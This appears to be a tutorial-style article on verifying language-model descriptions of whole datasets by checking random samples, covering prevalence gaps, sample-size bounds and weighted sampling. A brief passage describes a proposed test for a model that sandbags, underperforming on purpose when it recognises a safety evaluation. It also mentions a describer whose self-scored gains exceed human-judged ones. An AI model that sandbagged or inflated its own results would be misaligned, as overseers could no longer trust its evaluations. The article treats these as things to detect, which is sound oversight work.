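# Checking natural-language descriptions of whole datasets against individual samples

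## What a claim about a whole dataset says, and what checking it costs

Language models can read collections of text too large for a person to read, such as customer reviews or logs of chatbot conversations, and describe them in ordinary sentences. A doctor comparing two drugs might give a model thousands of patients' reports of their reactions and get back the finding that patients on drug A "mention feelings of paranoia" more often than patients on drug B. *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives this example and describes D5, a system that writes such comparisons. The finding is plausible, but nobody has read the reports to check it, and reading them all would defeat the purpose of using a model. A person can decide fairly quickly whether a single report mentions paranoia, though, so testing the finding on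 some of the reports is feasible. How much such a test can prove depends on exactly what the finding means.

### The predicate and the gap

Each report is an *item*, meaning one member of a dataset. An item could also be an image or a whole conversation. "Mentions feelings of paranoia" is a *predicate*, a phrase that is true or false of one item. The *prevalence* of a predicate is the share of items in a dataset for which it is true, and the *gap* is its prevalence in one dataset minus its prevalence in another. Suppose 600 of 10,000 reports on drug A mention paranoia, and 200 of 10,000 reports on drug B do. The prevalences are 6% and 2%, so the gap is 4 percentage points. "More often" is true because the gap is above zero.

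Zhong and colleagues write $h$ for the predicate and $T(h,x)$ for its truth on an item $x$. The quantity to check is then

$$V(h) = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{x \in A} T(h,x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x \in B} T(h,x),$$

the average truth of $h$ in A minus its average truth in B. They let $T$ take any value from 0 to 1, as a degree of certainty, and estimated it by asking three crowdworkers how sure they were and averaging the answers. For a predicate about mentioning family, $T$ is close to 1 on "My daughter loves me" and close to 0 on "I'm going to school". If every judgment is a plain yes or no, $V$ is exactly the gap in prevalence. With degrees of certainty it is a slightly different thing, since a hundred reports that leave the raters half sure add as much to $V$ as fifty clear cases.

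$V$ also doesn't show how common a property is in each dataset. D5 found that reviews of Air Canada's low-price subsidiary mention lack of legroom more often than reviews of the main airline, with an estimated $V$ of 0.16. That could mean 16% of the subsidiary's reviews and none of the main airline's, or 58% and 42%. Someone using such a claim, such as a doctor, would want both prevalences, which the check already produces.

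*Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language* (Zhong, Snell and colleagues, 2022), an earlier paper from the same group, tested descriptions on pairs of samples. A person sees one random item from each dataset and decides which fits the description better, and the score is the share of pairs sorted correctly. For a yes-or-no predicate, with ties counting as half, this share equals $\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}V$, so a score of 80% corresponds to a gap of 60 points. The paranoia example, with its gap of 4 points, would score 52%, barely better than chance, although a side effect three times as common on one drug could matter a great deal. One advantage of pairs is that they allow comparatives such as "is longer in sentence length", which is neither true nor false of a single sentence.

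The *describer* (papers also say "proposer") writes the description, and the *checker* ("verifier" or "validator") judges whether the predicate holds for one item. Either can be a person or a system. A *model judge* is a language model used as the checker. A *reference label* is the judgment on an item that researchers treat as correct, usually a careful human one.

### What the check costs

Finding a good description is expensive because there are infinitely many possible sentences. In the slides for their 2022 paper, Zhong, Snell and colleagues begin with a deliberately naive method in which people use every possible string of words to sort 100 random pairs, at about $10 per string. Because that would be unaffordable, they trained GPT-3 to propose promising candidates and a second model to imitate the human judgments. GPT-3's prompt could fit only five items from each dataset, so its descriptions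 of thousands of texts were based on only ten of them.

The most thorough way to check a candidate is to judge it on every item. For D5, Zhong and colleagues spent about $1,500 on crowdworkers to check 21 findings, each on fewer than 200 texts. This comes to roughly $70 a finding and at least 36 cents a text. Their corpora hold about 17,000 texts on average, so at the same rate, checking one finding against a whole corpus would cost about $6,000. Doing this for all 3,296 findings that D5 produced would cost about $20 million.

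One judgment costs cents but proves very little about the whole dataset. A report on drug A that mentions paranoia shows that the prevalence is above zero, but it could be anything from one report in 10,000 to all of them. Judging only a *sample*, a set of items drawn from the dataset, costs less than judging every item. If the draw is random, the share of true judgments in the sample estimates the prevalence. The likely error shrinks as the sample grows and hardly depends on the size of the dataset, so 200 texts can be enough to estimate the prevalence in 17,000.

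This works because the items are drawn at random. Twenty quotations that the describer picked as illustrations can't provide an estimate for the whole dataset. It also matters that the describer has not seen the items, because a sentence written to fit certain reports will tend to fit them even if it doesn't fit the rest. Zhong and colleagues therefore split each corpus in half. D5 wrote its findings from one half, and the human check used only *held-out items* from the other.

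### What one item can settle

Whether a single judgment is worth nearly nothing or settles the matter depends on the form of the claim.

| Claim about the reports on drug A | What one item can settle | What the rest of the check takes |
|---|---|---|
| "Some mention paranoia" | One true case proves it | Refuting it takes every item |
| "All mention paranoia" | One false case refutes it | Proving it takes every item |
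| "None mentions paranoia" | One true case refutes it | Proving it takes every item |
| "30% mention paranoia" | Practically nothing | A random sample of A |
| "More mention it than on drug B" | Practically nothing | Random samples of A and B |
| "The reports are varied", "the main themes are ..." | Nothing; the phrase does not apply to one item | Comparison of items with one another, or a search through the whole |

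(All of this assumes that the checker judges the item correctly.)

A describer that claims "some" can supply an example, and checking the claim then takes a single judgment, however many items were searched. No single item can establish a claim of "none". A sample can show that exceptions are probably rare, but a sample of 200 will usually miss an exception that occurs once in 10,000 items, and some uses depend on finding even one.

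A striking example shows that some samples have a property, but not how common the property is, though it is easily mistaken for evidence of a pattern. In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), who look for patterns in how AI models behave, distinguish a failure case, which is one bad output, from a failure mode, which is a relationship between kinds of input and kinds of output. There can be any number of hand-picked failure cases without a failure mode. In *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?* (2026), an AI agent audits a large collection of Slovak web pages for defects, and its instructions include the same rule: "a single strange document is not a finding." The agent has to show that a defect recurs, inspect documents that its search condition selects, including false matches, and measure how much of the corpus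 is affected.

### Claims that no single item can bear

Some sentences about datasets contain no predicate that applies to individual items. Zhong and colleagues encountered this problem in 2022. Without constraints, GPT-3 would typically complete their prompt with something like "is more positive, while sentences from group 0 are ungrammatical". The second half describes a group, but their checker looked only at individual texts. They solved the problem by barring GPT-3 from producing words like "group" and cutting off its output at the first comma or full stop.

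Variety is a property of this kind. In *Beyond One Output* (2026), a study of ways to display and compare many outputs of a language model, participants spoke freely about the "diversity" of the outputs but had no common way of measuring it. One participant described asking for stories about a boy and his pet and getting many different plots, all about a boy named Joe and a dog named Fido. Whether those stories count as similar depends on whether one compares names or plots. A checker can instead judge a narrower claim, such as "the two stories use the same names", on random pairs.

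Duplicates also exist only between items, and they are hard to count. *One note in three* (2026), a study of AI scribes (programs that write up medical consultations), contains 618 verified findings of errors in the notes. Grouping findings that one correction would fix gives about 265 distinct errors, while grouping findings with similar descriptions gives between 352 and 529. Verifying the findings one by one doesn't settle the number, because it depends on a definition of "the same error" that no single finding contains.

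Claims about correlation are easier to check. For "Reports that mention paranoia also tend to mention insomnia", the checker can judge each report on both predicates, even though the claim itself is not true or false of any one report. The claim then becomes an ordinary gap in the prevalence of insomnia between reports that mention paranoia and those that don't.

Even knowing $V$ exactly would not establish a causal claim, which needs a different kind of evidence. Doctors may prescribe drug A to patients who were already more anxious. Zhong and colleagues give an example from their own results, in which women describing happy moments mention children and family more often than men do. This could mean that family matters more to women's happiness, or only that women mention people of every sort more often. Testing a causal claim requires changing something and observing the result. The group's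 2022 system found that the spam in a popular dataset of spam messages contained more hyperlinks than the other messages did. Zhong and colleagues then gave ten of their own research messages containing links to a classifier trained on that dataset. It marked all ten as spam, but none of them after the links were removed. Ten messages were enough because each was compared with a copy of itself without links.

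### "Many", "tend to" and other missing numbers

Descriptions often leave out the number needed to check them. "Many patients mention paranoia" is neither true nor false until somebody decides how many patients count as "many". "Patients on drug A mention paranoia" is worse, because it doesn't look vague. Linguists call such sentences generics, meaning statements about a whole category without any quantifier. Peters and Chin-Yee point out in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* that "children like sweets" may refer to some children, most children or all of them.

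Language models tend to produce generics. Peters and Chin-Yee compared 4,900 summaries by ten models, the newest from early 2025, with the scientific texts they summarised. The odds of containing a broad, unrestricted conclusion were about twice as high for summaries of abstracts as for the abstracts themselves, and the most common change was from a quantified statement to a generic. The models differed widely, and the Claude models tested broadened conclusions little. Instructing models to avoid inaccuracies increased the broadening overall.

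Readers also disagree on how to fill the gap. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) asked 432 people to rate how widely one-sentence research conclusions apply, on a scale from "only to the people studied" to "all people". Laypeople read the generics more broadly than most scientists, and the two language models tested, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek, read them more broadly still. So the describer, the doctor and the patient could all accept the same sentence about drug A and believe three different things. Two checkers could also judge every report identically and still disagree about whether the sentence is true.

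The remedy is to fix a threshold before counting. Madras and colleagues state every hypothesis with one. In their example, the starting assumption is that a model asked to summarise a famous novel writes more than 100 words "at most 20% of the time", and a discovery is a statistical rejection of that assumption. *Foundation Models for Oversight*, from Transluce, an organisation that builds tools for overseeing AI systems, applies the same approach to a harder question: when a model "sandbags", that is, performs below its ability because it recognises a test. In the proposed check, the model does the same 20 tasks with and without a label announcing a safety evaluation. A model judge rates the skill of each answer from 0 to 10, and the claim counts as true if the average drops by more than 1.5 points under the label. This check is open to two useful objections that could not be made to the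 original question, that 1.5 is arbitrary and that a drop in skill need not be deliberate.

"More often" also has a threshold, a difference of zero, which may be lower than readers assume. In a large enough dataset, 2.01% against 2.00% makes the sentence true. The D5 test checks only whether $V$ is above zero. A doctor would do better to require a minimum gap, perhaps two percentage points.

Thresholds make the quantity precise but don't make the predicate any less vague. For example, it is unclear whether "I felt my neighbours were watching me" mentions paranoia. Zhong and colleagues concede that there is "no canonical way to interpret a natural language hypothesis", and cite evidence that people from different social backgrounds disagree about which sentences are offensive.

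### Truth and coverage

Even if the check correctly confirms the paranoia finding, with a sizeable gap, the doctor may still have a bad description. Suppose 2% of the reports on drug A mention suicidal thoughts and the model left this out. Checking the reports for paranoia will not reveal the omission. *Coverage* is the share of what matters in the dataset that the description mentions, and it is separate from whether the description's claims are true.

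The D5 evaluation measured truth and relevance to the user's goal. Relevance needs a separate score because "achieves higher scores" is true of high-scoring essays but does not describe how they are written. The evaluation did not measure coverage, as Zhong and colleagues acknowledge, and nothing in the scoring discouraged D5 from giving the same complaint twice, as "the rude and unprofessional attitude of the staff" and "the staff being rude and unhelpful".

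Coverage is harder to check because nobody has a list of everything that matters. A person can read random reports and note what the description fails to mention, but this takes longer than answering yes or no, and a few hundred reports may contain no examples of something rare. "The main themes are cost and rude staff" has the same problem. A sample can show how common both themes are, but calling them the *main* themes is also a claim about every theme the describer did not name. Once somebody proposes a specific omission, a sample can test it, because "2% of reports mention suicidal thoughts" is an ordinary claim about prevalence.

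### Hard to find, easier to check

Jacob Steinhardt, a co-author of both papers by Zhong and colleagues and a co-founder of Transluce, has built a research programme on this difference in effort. In an essay on "oversight assistants", AI systems that help people understand what other AI systems are doing, Steinhardt argues that most tasks in this work are "self-verifiable", meaning that an answer is hard to find but comparatively easy to verify once found. Examples include describing a large collection of transcripts and finding an input that makes a model misbehave. If this is right, developers can generate many candidate answers, score them automatically and train specialised assistants on the scores, without needing people who already know the answers.

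In the 2022 paper, for example, the system described the two halves of a well-known dataset as quotes from film reviews and plot summaries of films. Researchers had been using the dataset to test whether a model can tell subjective from objective sentences. Several research teams had missed where the sentences came from, but Zhong and colleagues confirmed it by reading one passage in the paper that introduced the dataset. The sources were a film review site and plot summaries.

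In a small experiment on the training idea, Zhong and colleagues had a model propose several descriptions of small groups of texts, score them itself, and learn from the best. The average $V$ rose from 0.22 to 0.37 by the model's own scoring, but only from 0.07 to 0.10 by the crowdworkers' judgment. The improvement was real, but most of the gain in the model's own scores was not. The programme has grown a good deal since. In *Oversight Foundation Models*, a talk given in September, Steinhardt (2026) described assistants of up to 1.1 trillion parameters and scaling laws for eliciting specified behaviours from a model. Elicitation is a favourable case for the thesis because the assistant has to produce an example, and one example is enough to prove a claim about "some".

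Steinhardt cautions that easier does not mean trivial, and that deciding exactly which behaviour one cares about often takes careful thought. Other tasks lack the asymmetry altogether. Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* (2025) notes that a sudoku is hard to solve but trivial to check, while checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as computing it, and fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. Claims about datasets cover this whole range. A claim that some samples have a property, with an example attached, is close to sudoku. A claim to have named all the main themes is closer to the addition, since the checker more or less has to repeat the describer's work.

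A long AI-written report on a dataset can end up like the essay. The thesis compares the effort of finding a *true* description with the effort of checking one, but a describer can produce plausible descriptions, true or not, with almost no effort. Checking had already become the bottleneck with D5, where people checked 21 of the 3,296 findings.

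## How many items must be checked

Crowdworkers read fewer than 200 texts to check each of D5's findings. Whether that is enough depends on how precise the answer must be, how rare the property is and how many claims the check must cover. This section starts with a checker who never misjudges an item and draws items completely at random, because the arithmetic is simplest in that case.

### Why the size of the dataset hardly matters

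Suppose a share $p$ of the reports on drug A mention paranoia. A checker draws one report at random and writes down 1 for a hit (a report that mentions paranoia) and 0 otherwise. The average of that number is $p$, and its variance, the average squared distance from the average, is $p(1-p)$. Variances of independent draws add up, so the total over $n$ draws has variance $np(1-p)$. Dividing the total by $n$ gives the share of hits in the sample, $\hat p$, and divides the variance by $n^2$:

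$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat p) = \frac{p(1-p)}{n}.$$

The square root of this is the standard error, roughly the typical distance between the sample's share and the true one. It does not depend on $N$, the number of items in the dataset. Because of the square root, halving the error requires checking four times as many items.

The dataset size $N$ matters only because a checker doesn't read the same text twice. Drawing $n$ texts without replacement multiplies the variance of the estimate by $(N-n)/(N-1)$, the finite-population correction, which falls to zero when the checker reads everything. When a checker reads 200 texts from an average D5 corpus of 17,000, the correction lowers the standard error by 0.6%.

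In a reasonably large sample, $\hat p$ follows a bell curve closely unless $p$ is near 0 or 1, and 95% of a bell curve lies within 1.96 standard errors of its centre. The range $\hat p \pm 1.96$ standard errors is therefore a 95% confidence interval. If many checkers each drew their own sample and computed this range, about 95% of the ranges would contain the true prevalence. For a margin of error $e$, the checker needs

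$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{e^2}.$$

The checker doesn't know $p$ beforehand, but $p(1-p)$ is at most 0.25, its value at $p = 50\%$. With that worst case and a margin of 5 percentage points, the formula gives 384.16, which rounds up to 385 items.

Researchers use this number a lot. *LLM Code Smells* (2026), a study of poor coding practices in software that calls language models, starts from 384.16 and labels 381 files. Its whole corpus has 171,194 files, and labelling all of it would have taken well over 5,000 hours. Matalonga, Amalfitano and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating Discovery*, built a tool that uses a language model to screen web documents about testing aircraft software. They had a pool of 8,482 documents and applied the finite-population correction:

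$$\frac{384.16}{1 + 383.16/8482} \approx 367.6,$$

or 368 documents. The same calculation for other sizes gives:

| Items in the dataset | Items to check for ±5 points at 95% |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 278 |
| 8,482 | 368 |
| 17,000 | 376 |
| 100,000 | 383 |
| 10 million | 385 |

Five points is a sensible margin for a property that half the items have, and a poor one for anything rare. In an earlier screening of 1,506 documents, Matalonga and colleagues had judged 60 relevant, about 4%. At that prevalence $p(1-p)$ is small, and 368 documents give a margin of about 2 points rather than 5. But 2 points is still half of the quantity itself. (They wanted the sample mainly for comparing the model's votes with their own, where this matters less.)

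For this reason, *Analytical Queries for Unstructured Data* (Kang, 2025), a survey of database methods for text and video, separates absolute error targets, such as "within 2 points", from relative ones, such as "within 10% of the true value". For a relative target $r$, the formula becomes $n = 1.96^2(1-p)/(r^2p)$, so $n$ grows quickly as $p$ shrinks. Estimating a prevalence to within 10% of its true value takes 385 items if the prevalence is 50% and 18,824 if it is 2%.

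### A guarantee in place of an approximation

The bell curve is only an approximation. Hoeffding's inequality, from 1963, holds for every sample size and every prevalence. For yes-or-no judgments, the chance that the sample's share misses the true one by $\varepsilon$ or more is at most $2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. Setting this equal to an acceptable failure rate $\delta$ and solving for $n$ gives

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

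With $\delta = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the answer is 738 items, nearly twice the 385. *Concentration inequalities for sampling without replacement* (Bardenet and Maillard, 2015) explains that Hoeffding also showed that such bounds hold for draws without replacement, so the guarantee covers a checker who never reads an item twice.

At a prevalence of 50%, both calculations use the same variance and differ only in how much probability they allow in the tails. Hoeffding's formula bounds the chance of landing more than $z$ standard errors away at $2e^{-z^2/2}$. At $z = 1.96$ that bound is 29%, while the bell curve gives 5%. Lowering the bound to 5% requires raising $z$ to 2.72, which multiplies the sample size by $(2.72/1.96)^2$, or about 1.92, the ratio of 738 to 385. A checker who reads 738 items will actually miss by more than 5 points less than 1% of the time, but the 5% guarantee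 doesn't depend on the bell curve being a good approximation.

Hoeffding's bound requires many more unnecessary checks when a property is rare, because it ignores the small variance. For example, 2% of the 10,000 reports on drug B mention paranoia. To estimate that share within 1 percentage point, the normal formula requires 753 reports and Hoeffding's bound requires 18,445, more than the dataset contains. Bernstein's inequality also gives a guarantee, but it uses the variance and requires 1,692. A checker who doesn't know the variance can use Bardenet and Maillard's version, which estimates it from the sample.

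Hoeffding's bound can require a sample larger than the dataset. Serfling (1974) fixed this by tightening the bound for samples that cover a large part of the dataset, replacing the sample size $n$ with $n/(1-(n-1)/N)$, where $N$ is the size of the dataset. This cuts the required sample from 18,445 to about 6,500 for drug B, and from 738 to 679 for the pool of 8,482 documents. The guarantee is therefore practical for common properties and wide error margins, but for rare properties Bernstein's version or an exact calculation is better.

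### A gap takes more

A comparison needs a sample from each dataset, and both samples contribute error. With $n$ items from each, the variance of the estimated gap is the sum of the two variances, at worst twice that of a single prevalence. A margin of 5 points then takes 769 items from each dataset, or 1,538 in all, four times as many as one prevalence. In Hoeffding's version, the estimated gap is a sum of $2n$ numbers, each of which can shift it by at most $1/n$. The chance of an error of $\varepsilon$ or more is at most $2e^{-n\varepsilon^2}$, which gives

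$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

from each dataset, or 1,476 for the same 5 points.

In the paranoia example, the prevalences are 6% and 2%. Suppose the checker reads 100 reports on each drug, slightly more than the D5 raters read for a finding. The margin of error on the 4-point gap is 5.4 points, so a typical interval includes zero, and the check usually fails to confirm a true finding.

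With 183 reports on each drug, the margin shrinks to 4 points, the same size as the gap. The estimate falls below 4 about as often as above it, so the interval excludes zero only half the time. Excluding zero in 80% of checks takes about 373 reports on each drug. A doctor who wants evidence of a gap of at least 2 points, rather than any gap above zero, needs about 1,490 on each for the same 80%. A check of two hundred texts can therefore confirm a large gap, such as 30 points, but will miss most small ones.

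### Many claims at once

A describer rarely makes just one claim. If it makes 60 and the checker computes a 95% interval for each, about three of the intervals will miss the truth. The union bound is the simplest remedy. The chance that at least one of several things goes wrong is never more than the sum of their separate chances, so holding each of $m$ claims to a failure rate of $\delta/m$ keeps the total at $\delta$. In Hoeffding's formula, $m$ sits inside the logarithm:

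$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2m/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

Checking 60 claims about prevalence with a margin of 5 points takes 1,557 items, compared with 738 for a single claim. Checking all 3,296 D5 findings, if they were treated as such claims about one dataset, would take 2,358. The same items can be used for every claim. Sharing them makes the errors correlated, because one unlucky sample can affect every estimate, but the union bound still holds.

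Each of the 1,557 items must be judged against all 60 claims, which takes 93,420 judgments, compared with 738 for a single claim. The number of claims accounts for a factor of 60 in that increase, and the larger sample required by the union bound accounts for only a factor of about two. At the 36 cents a text that Zhong and colleagues paid, the cost rises from about $270 to about $34,000, although it would be lower if raters answered several questions in one reading.

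Database systems use the same method. *LLM-Driven Online Aggregation for Unstructured Text Analytics* (Hui, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes OLLA, a system that uses a language model to sort texts into categories and reports running estimates of each category's share. OLLA divides the permitted error rate by the number of categories.

The bound holds only for claims fixed before anyone looks at the judgments. A describer that reads the checked items and then writes 60 sentences has in effect chosen from all the sentences it could have written, so 60 is too low a count to use in the formula. Controlling the false discovery rate, the expected share of accepted claims that are false, is a looser standard and usually requires checking fewer items.

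### When the sample contains no hits

Suppose the checker reads 300 random reports and none mentions paranoia. The normal interval is useless here: with $\hat p = 0$ it runs from zero to zero, as if the checker had proved absence. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, work out the exact limit. If the prevalence is $p$, then $n$ draws all miss with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% gives the largest prevalence that is still reasonably compatible with finding nothing:

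$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

For 300 reports this is 0.99%. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, so the limit is about $3/n$, which statisticians call the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons reporting complication rates of zero, for series of more than 30 operations.

A small sample with no hits can rule out a high rate. Carter and Woolson's example is a cancer drug that causes permanent hearing loss in up to 31% of patients. If seven patients receive the drug with a protective treatment and none loses hearing, the rate with the treatment is below 31% at 90% confidence. But seven patients are too few to reliably distinguish a rate of 1% from a rate of 10%.

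The rule of three gives an upper limit, which is a bad estimate of the actual frequency. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulators' guidance to drug companies is to use the rule to assign a frequency to side effects discovered only after a drug went on sale. This can make a side effect that nobody saw in the trials look more common than it is.

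If 1 item in 1,000 has a property, the chance that 300 random draws all miss it is $0.999^{300}$, or 74%. A 95% chance of seeing even one case takes 2,995 draws. Showing that no item has the property is harder still, and it is the one kind of claim for which the size of the dataset matters a great deal. If a dataset contains exactly one exception, a random sample of $n$ of its $N$ items includes it with probability $n/N$, so a checker who wants to be 95% sure of catching it has to read 95% of the dataset. *Missing data as data* makes the same point with burglaries, where no reports from 99% of a city's residents is much better evidence that none occurred than no reports from 10%.

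Very low counts also make the normal interval inaccurate. With 4 hits in 200 items, it runs from 0.1% to 3.9%, while an exact interval, computed from the binomial distribution, runs from about 0.5% to 5.0%. The exact interval correctly extends further above the observed 2% than below it, because a true prevalence of 5% could still produce only 4 hits.

### Looking where the property is likely

A checker who has some idea where the hits are can do better than a plain random draw. In stratified sampling, the checker divides the dataset into parts, called strata, and draws a random sample from each. If stratum $h$ has $N_h$ items, of which the checker reads $n_h$ and finds $r_h$ hits, then the estimated number of hits in the dataset is $\sum_h N_h r_h/n_h$. *AMLworld-Compact* (2026), which describes a cheaper way to test language models on money-laundering data, uses the standard formula for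 the variance of such a total:

$$\sum_h N_h\,(N_h-n_h)\,\frac{s_h^2}{n_h},$$

where $s_h^2$ is the variance of the judgments within the stratum. Only differences inside the strata count, so if all the items in a stratum were alike, one judgment would settle it.

Real strata are much less pure, so the savings are smaller. Suppose half the reports on drug A come from a clinic where 11% mention paranoia, and half from a clinic where 1% do. Splitting the sample evenly between the clinics lowers the variance by only 4% compared with a plain draw. A rule called Neyman allocation makes each $n_h$ proportional to $N_h s_h$, which takes about three quarters of the sample from the first clinic and lowers the variance by 25%. The checker doesn't know $s_h$ in advance and has to estimate it from a small pilot sample. Kang reports that a system built this way needed up to half as many labels as uniform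 sampling.

OLLA forms its strata automatically by converting each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and grouping texts with similar numbers. It regroups them as the model's answers come in. Hui and colleagues report that OLLA came within 1 point of the true answer in under 4% of the time needed to process everything. Any random sample of a large dataset would provide most of that saving, even without strata.

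Anyone who samples in strata has to weight the results by stratum size. *From a Word-Level Dictionary to Sentence-Level Semantics* (2026), a study of how to detect expressions of grievance in several languages, labels sentences that score high on a word list, sentences that score low, and a plain random sample. According to the paper, the high scorers show how often the word list is right when it flags a sentence, the low scorers show what it misses, and pooling the two in an arbitrary mixture "estimates no well-defined quantity".

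Importance sampling takes the idea further by giving each item its own chance of selection. Let $p(x)$ be the chance of drawing item $x$ in a plain random draw, which is $1/N$ for every item, and let $q(x)$ be the chance the checker actually uses. Each judgment then counts with weight $p(x)/q(x)$. An item with ten times the usual chance of selection counts a tenth as much. On average this cancels the tilt exactly:

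$$\sum_x q(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,T(h,x) \;=\; \sum_x p(x)\,T(h,x),$$

and the right-hand side is the prevalence. This holds however bad the checker's guesses about $q$ were, provided that $q(x)$ is above zero for every item that could be a hit. Bad guesses make the estimate noisier but don't bias it.

The ideal $q$ would select only hits, which requires already knowing which items are hits. In practice, a model that takes little compute gives each item a score $s(x)$ between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to be a hit. Kang notes that if the scores are accurate probabilities, it is best to draw items in proportion to the square root of their scores, because the variance of the estimate depends on $\sum_x p(x)^2 s(x)/q(x)$, which is smallest when $q(x)$ is proportional to $\sqrt{s(x)}$. An item with a score of 0.81 should then have 9 times the chance of an item with a score of 0.01, whereas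 drawing in proportion to the score itself would give it 81 times the chance. The gains can be large for rare properties. In a crowd study, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, needed about 30 times fewer labels than with uniform sampling.

Pinterest has used the method daily for over a year. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, estimate the share of views on Pinterest that go to content breaking a given rule. They set each item's chance of selection by multiplying its views by a risk score, and add a small constant to the score so that no item's chance is zero. They never use the score as a label. If the scoring model gets worse, the intervals widen but the estimate stays centred on the true share.

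Very uneven weights are the main danger. Dobi and colleagues monitor this with the effective sample size, $(\sum a_i)^2/\sum a_i^2$, where $a_i$ is the weight of the $i$-th judgment. If 99 judgments have weight 1 and one has weight 100, the effective sample size is about four.

### A rare property and a good score

In a hypothetical dataset of 100,000 items, 100 have the property. A score that takes little compute puts 90 of these in its top 1,000, so the prevalence is 9% in the top part and about 0.01% in the other 99,000 items. The checker labels 200 random items from each part without access to these figures.

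The checker finds about 18 hits in the top part. Each stands for 5 items, which gives an estimate of 90, with a 95% interval of roughly 55 to 130. This already gives a useful lower bound of about 55 items with the property, whatever the remainder contains. A plain random sample of 400 would contain no hits 67% of the time.

The checker has a 98% chance of finding nothing in its sample of 200 from the remainder. By the rule of three, the prevalence there could still be as high as 1.5%, or 1,485 of the 99,000 items. The upper bound for the whole dataset is therefore about 1,600, sixteen times the true number. By the union bound, both limits hold together with about 90% confidence. The high upper bound is justified because if the remainder contained 500 items with the property instead of 10, the sample would still contain none of them 36% of the time.

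The estimate also depends heavily on whether the sample includes a hit from the remainder. Each such hit stands for 495 items, so in the 2% of checks that find one, the estimate jumps from about 90 to about 585. The average over all possible samples is exactly 100, but almost no single sample gets close to 100 by measuring the remainder accurately. When the sample finds no hits in the remainder, $s_h^2$ there is zero, so the standard variance formula leaves out the part of the dataset with the most uncertainty.

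A better score wouldn't lower the upper bound. Even if the top 1,000 contained all 100 items, the checker would see the same empty sample from the remainder and could exclude no more than before. Only more labels in the remainder help, and bringing its limit down to 100 items takes almost 3,000 of them without a hit. Moving labels around changes which bound is good:

| How the checker spends 400 labels | Typical hits | Lower bound | Upper bound |
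|---|---|---|---|
| At random from all 100,000 | 0 | 0 | 750 |
| 200 in the top part, 200 in the remainder | 18 and 0 | about 55 | about 1,600 |
| 80 in the top part, 320 in the remainder | 7 and 0 | about 35 | about 1,100 |

Lawyers meet this problem when they search millions of documents for evidence and have to show that they found most of it. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (Webber, 2012) studies how to estimate recall, the share of relevant documents that a search retrieves. Small samples of the unretrieved documents often contain nothing relevant, which makes the search look perfect. In the worked example, true recall is 90%, the sample suggests 100%, and the labels can't rule out a recall of 6%. Webber found that using about 80% of the labels on unretrieved documents gave close to the narrowest confidence intervals for recall across a range of searches. He also found that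 the normal approximation, then in official use for evaluating such searches, could put the upper limit for recall at 107%.

### Where the formulas fail

These numbers assume independent random draws from the dataset that the claim describes. Clustered items often break the independence assumption. Suppose a checker needs 385 reports and, for convenience, picks 77 patients at random and reads five reports from each. Reports by one patient resemble one another, so each additional report from that patient adds less information. The variance of the estimate grows by a factor of $1+(m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of reports per patient and $\rho$ is the correlation between them. With a correlation of 0.5 the factor is 3, so the 385 reports give the same precision as about 128 independent ones, and the margin of error is nearly 9 points instead of 5.

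Clusters and duplicates don't cause this harm if the checker draws single items at random and the claim concerns only this dataset. A complaint pasted in 500 times does make up 500 of the dataset's items. But the copies can mislead a reader who takes the claim to be about patients or next year's reports, because all 500 are evidence about one person. *AMLworld-Compact* states explicitly that its intervals don't extend to new populations.

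*LLM Code Smells* samples files in proportion to the size of each software project, because a plain random draw "would be dominated by large repositories". But proportional sampling gives large projects the same average share as a plain draw, and only stops that share from varying by chance. To support a claim about the typical project rather than the typical file, every project must be weighted equally.

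No sample-size formula applies to a convenience sample. When a checker takes items because they were at hand, $q(x)$ is unknown, so weights cannot correct the result, and a larger sample makes the estimate more precise without showing which population it describes. Matalonga and colleagues used up to ten conveniently chosen documents only to program their tool, and drew the 368 documents at random.

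Even a random sample can become a convenience sample when items are missing. The tool failed to obtain 95 of those 368 documents, and the model judged 11 of the other 273 (4%) relevant. If those judgments were correct, the relevant share of the full sample could be from 3%, if none of the missing documents is relevant, to 29%, if all are. The planned margin of 5 points doesn't include this uncertainty, which is several times larger.

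The last problem is stopping when the result looks good. If there is no real gap between two datasets, a checker who looks once at a 95% interval will wrongly report one 5% of the time. Looking after each of five equal batches, and stopping as soon as the interval excludes zero, raises this to about 14%, and ten looks raise it to about 19%. Stopping when the interval is narrow enough can also mislead, because the normal interval has zero width after 20 items without a hit, so the check would end there with an estimated prevalence of zero. Webber points out that people who evaluate their own search also have a reason to keep the sample small, since every further document might be one they missed. The checker can fix the number of items in advance, or use wider intervals that remain valid at any stopping time.

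## What a few items can prove when the describer is not trusted

The formulas for sample size assume that nobody interferes with the draw. A drug company that describes its own patients' reports might interfere by choosing which reports a doctor sees, or by wording the description to fit the reports the doctor will see. *Interactive Proofs For Distribution Testing With Conditional Oracles* (Biswas, Bun and colleagues, 2025) is motivated by this sort of case, in which a company can afford to collect huge amounts of data, its users can't, and the company may have reasons to lie. A method that works against a liar also works against a language model that is merely wrong, so the theory is useful even when nobody suspects lying.

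### Provers and verifiers

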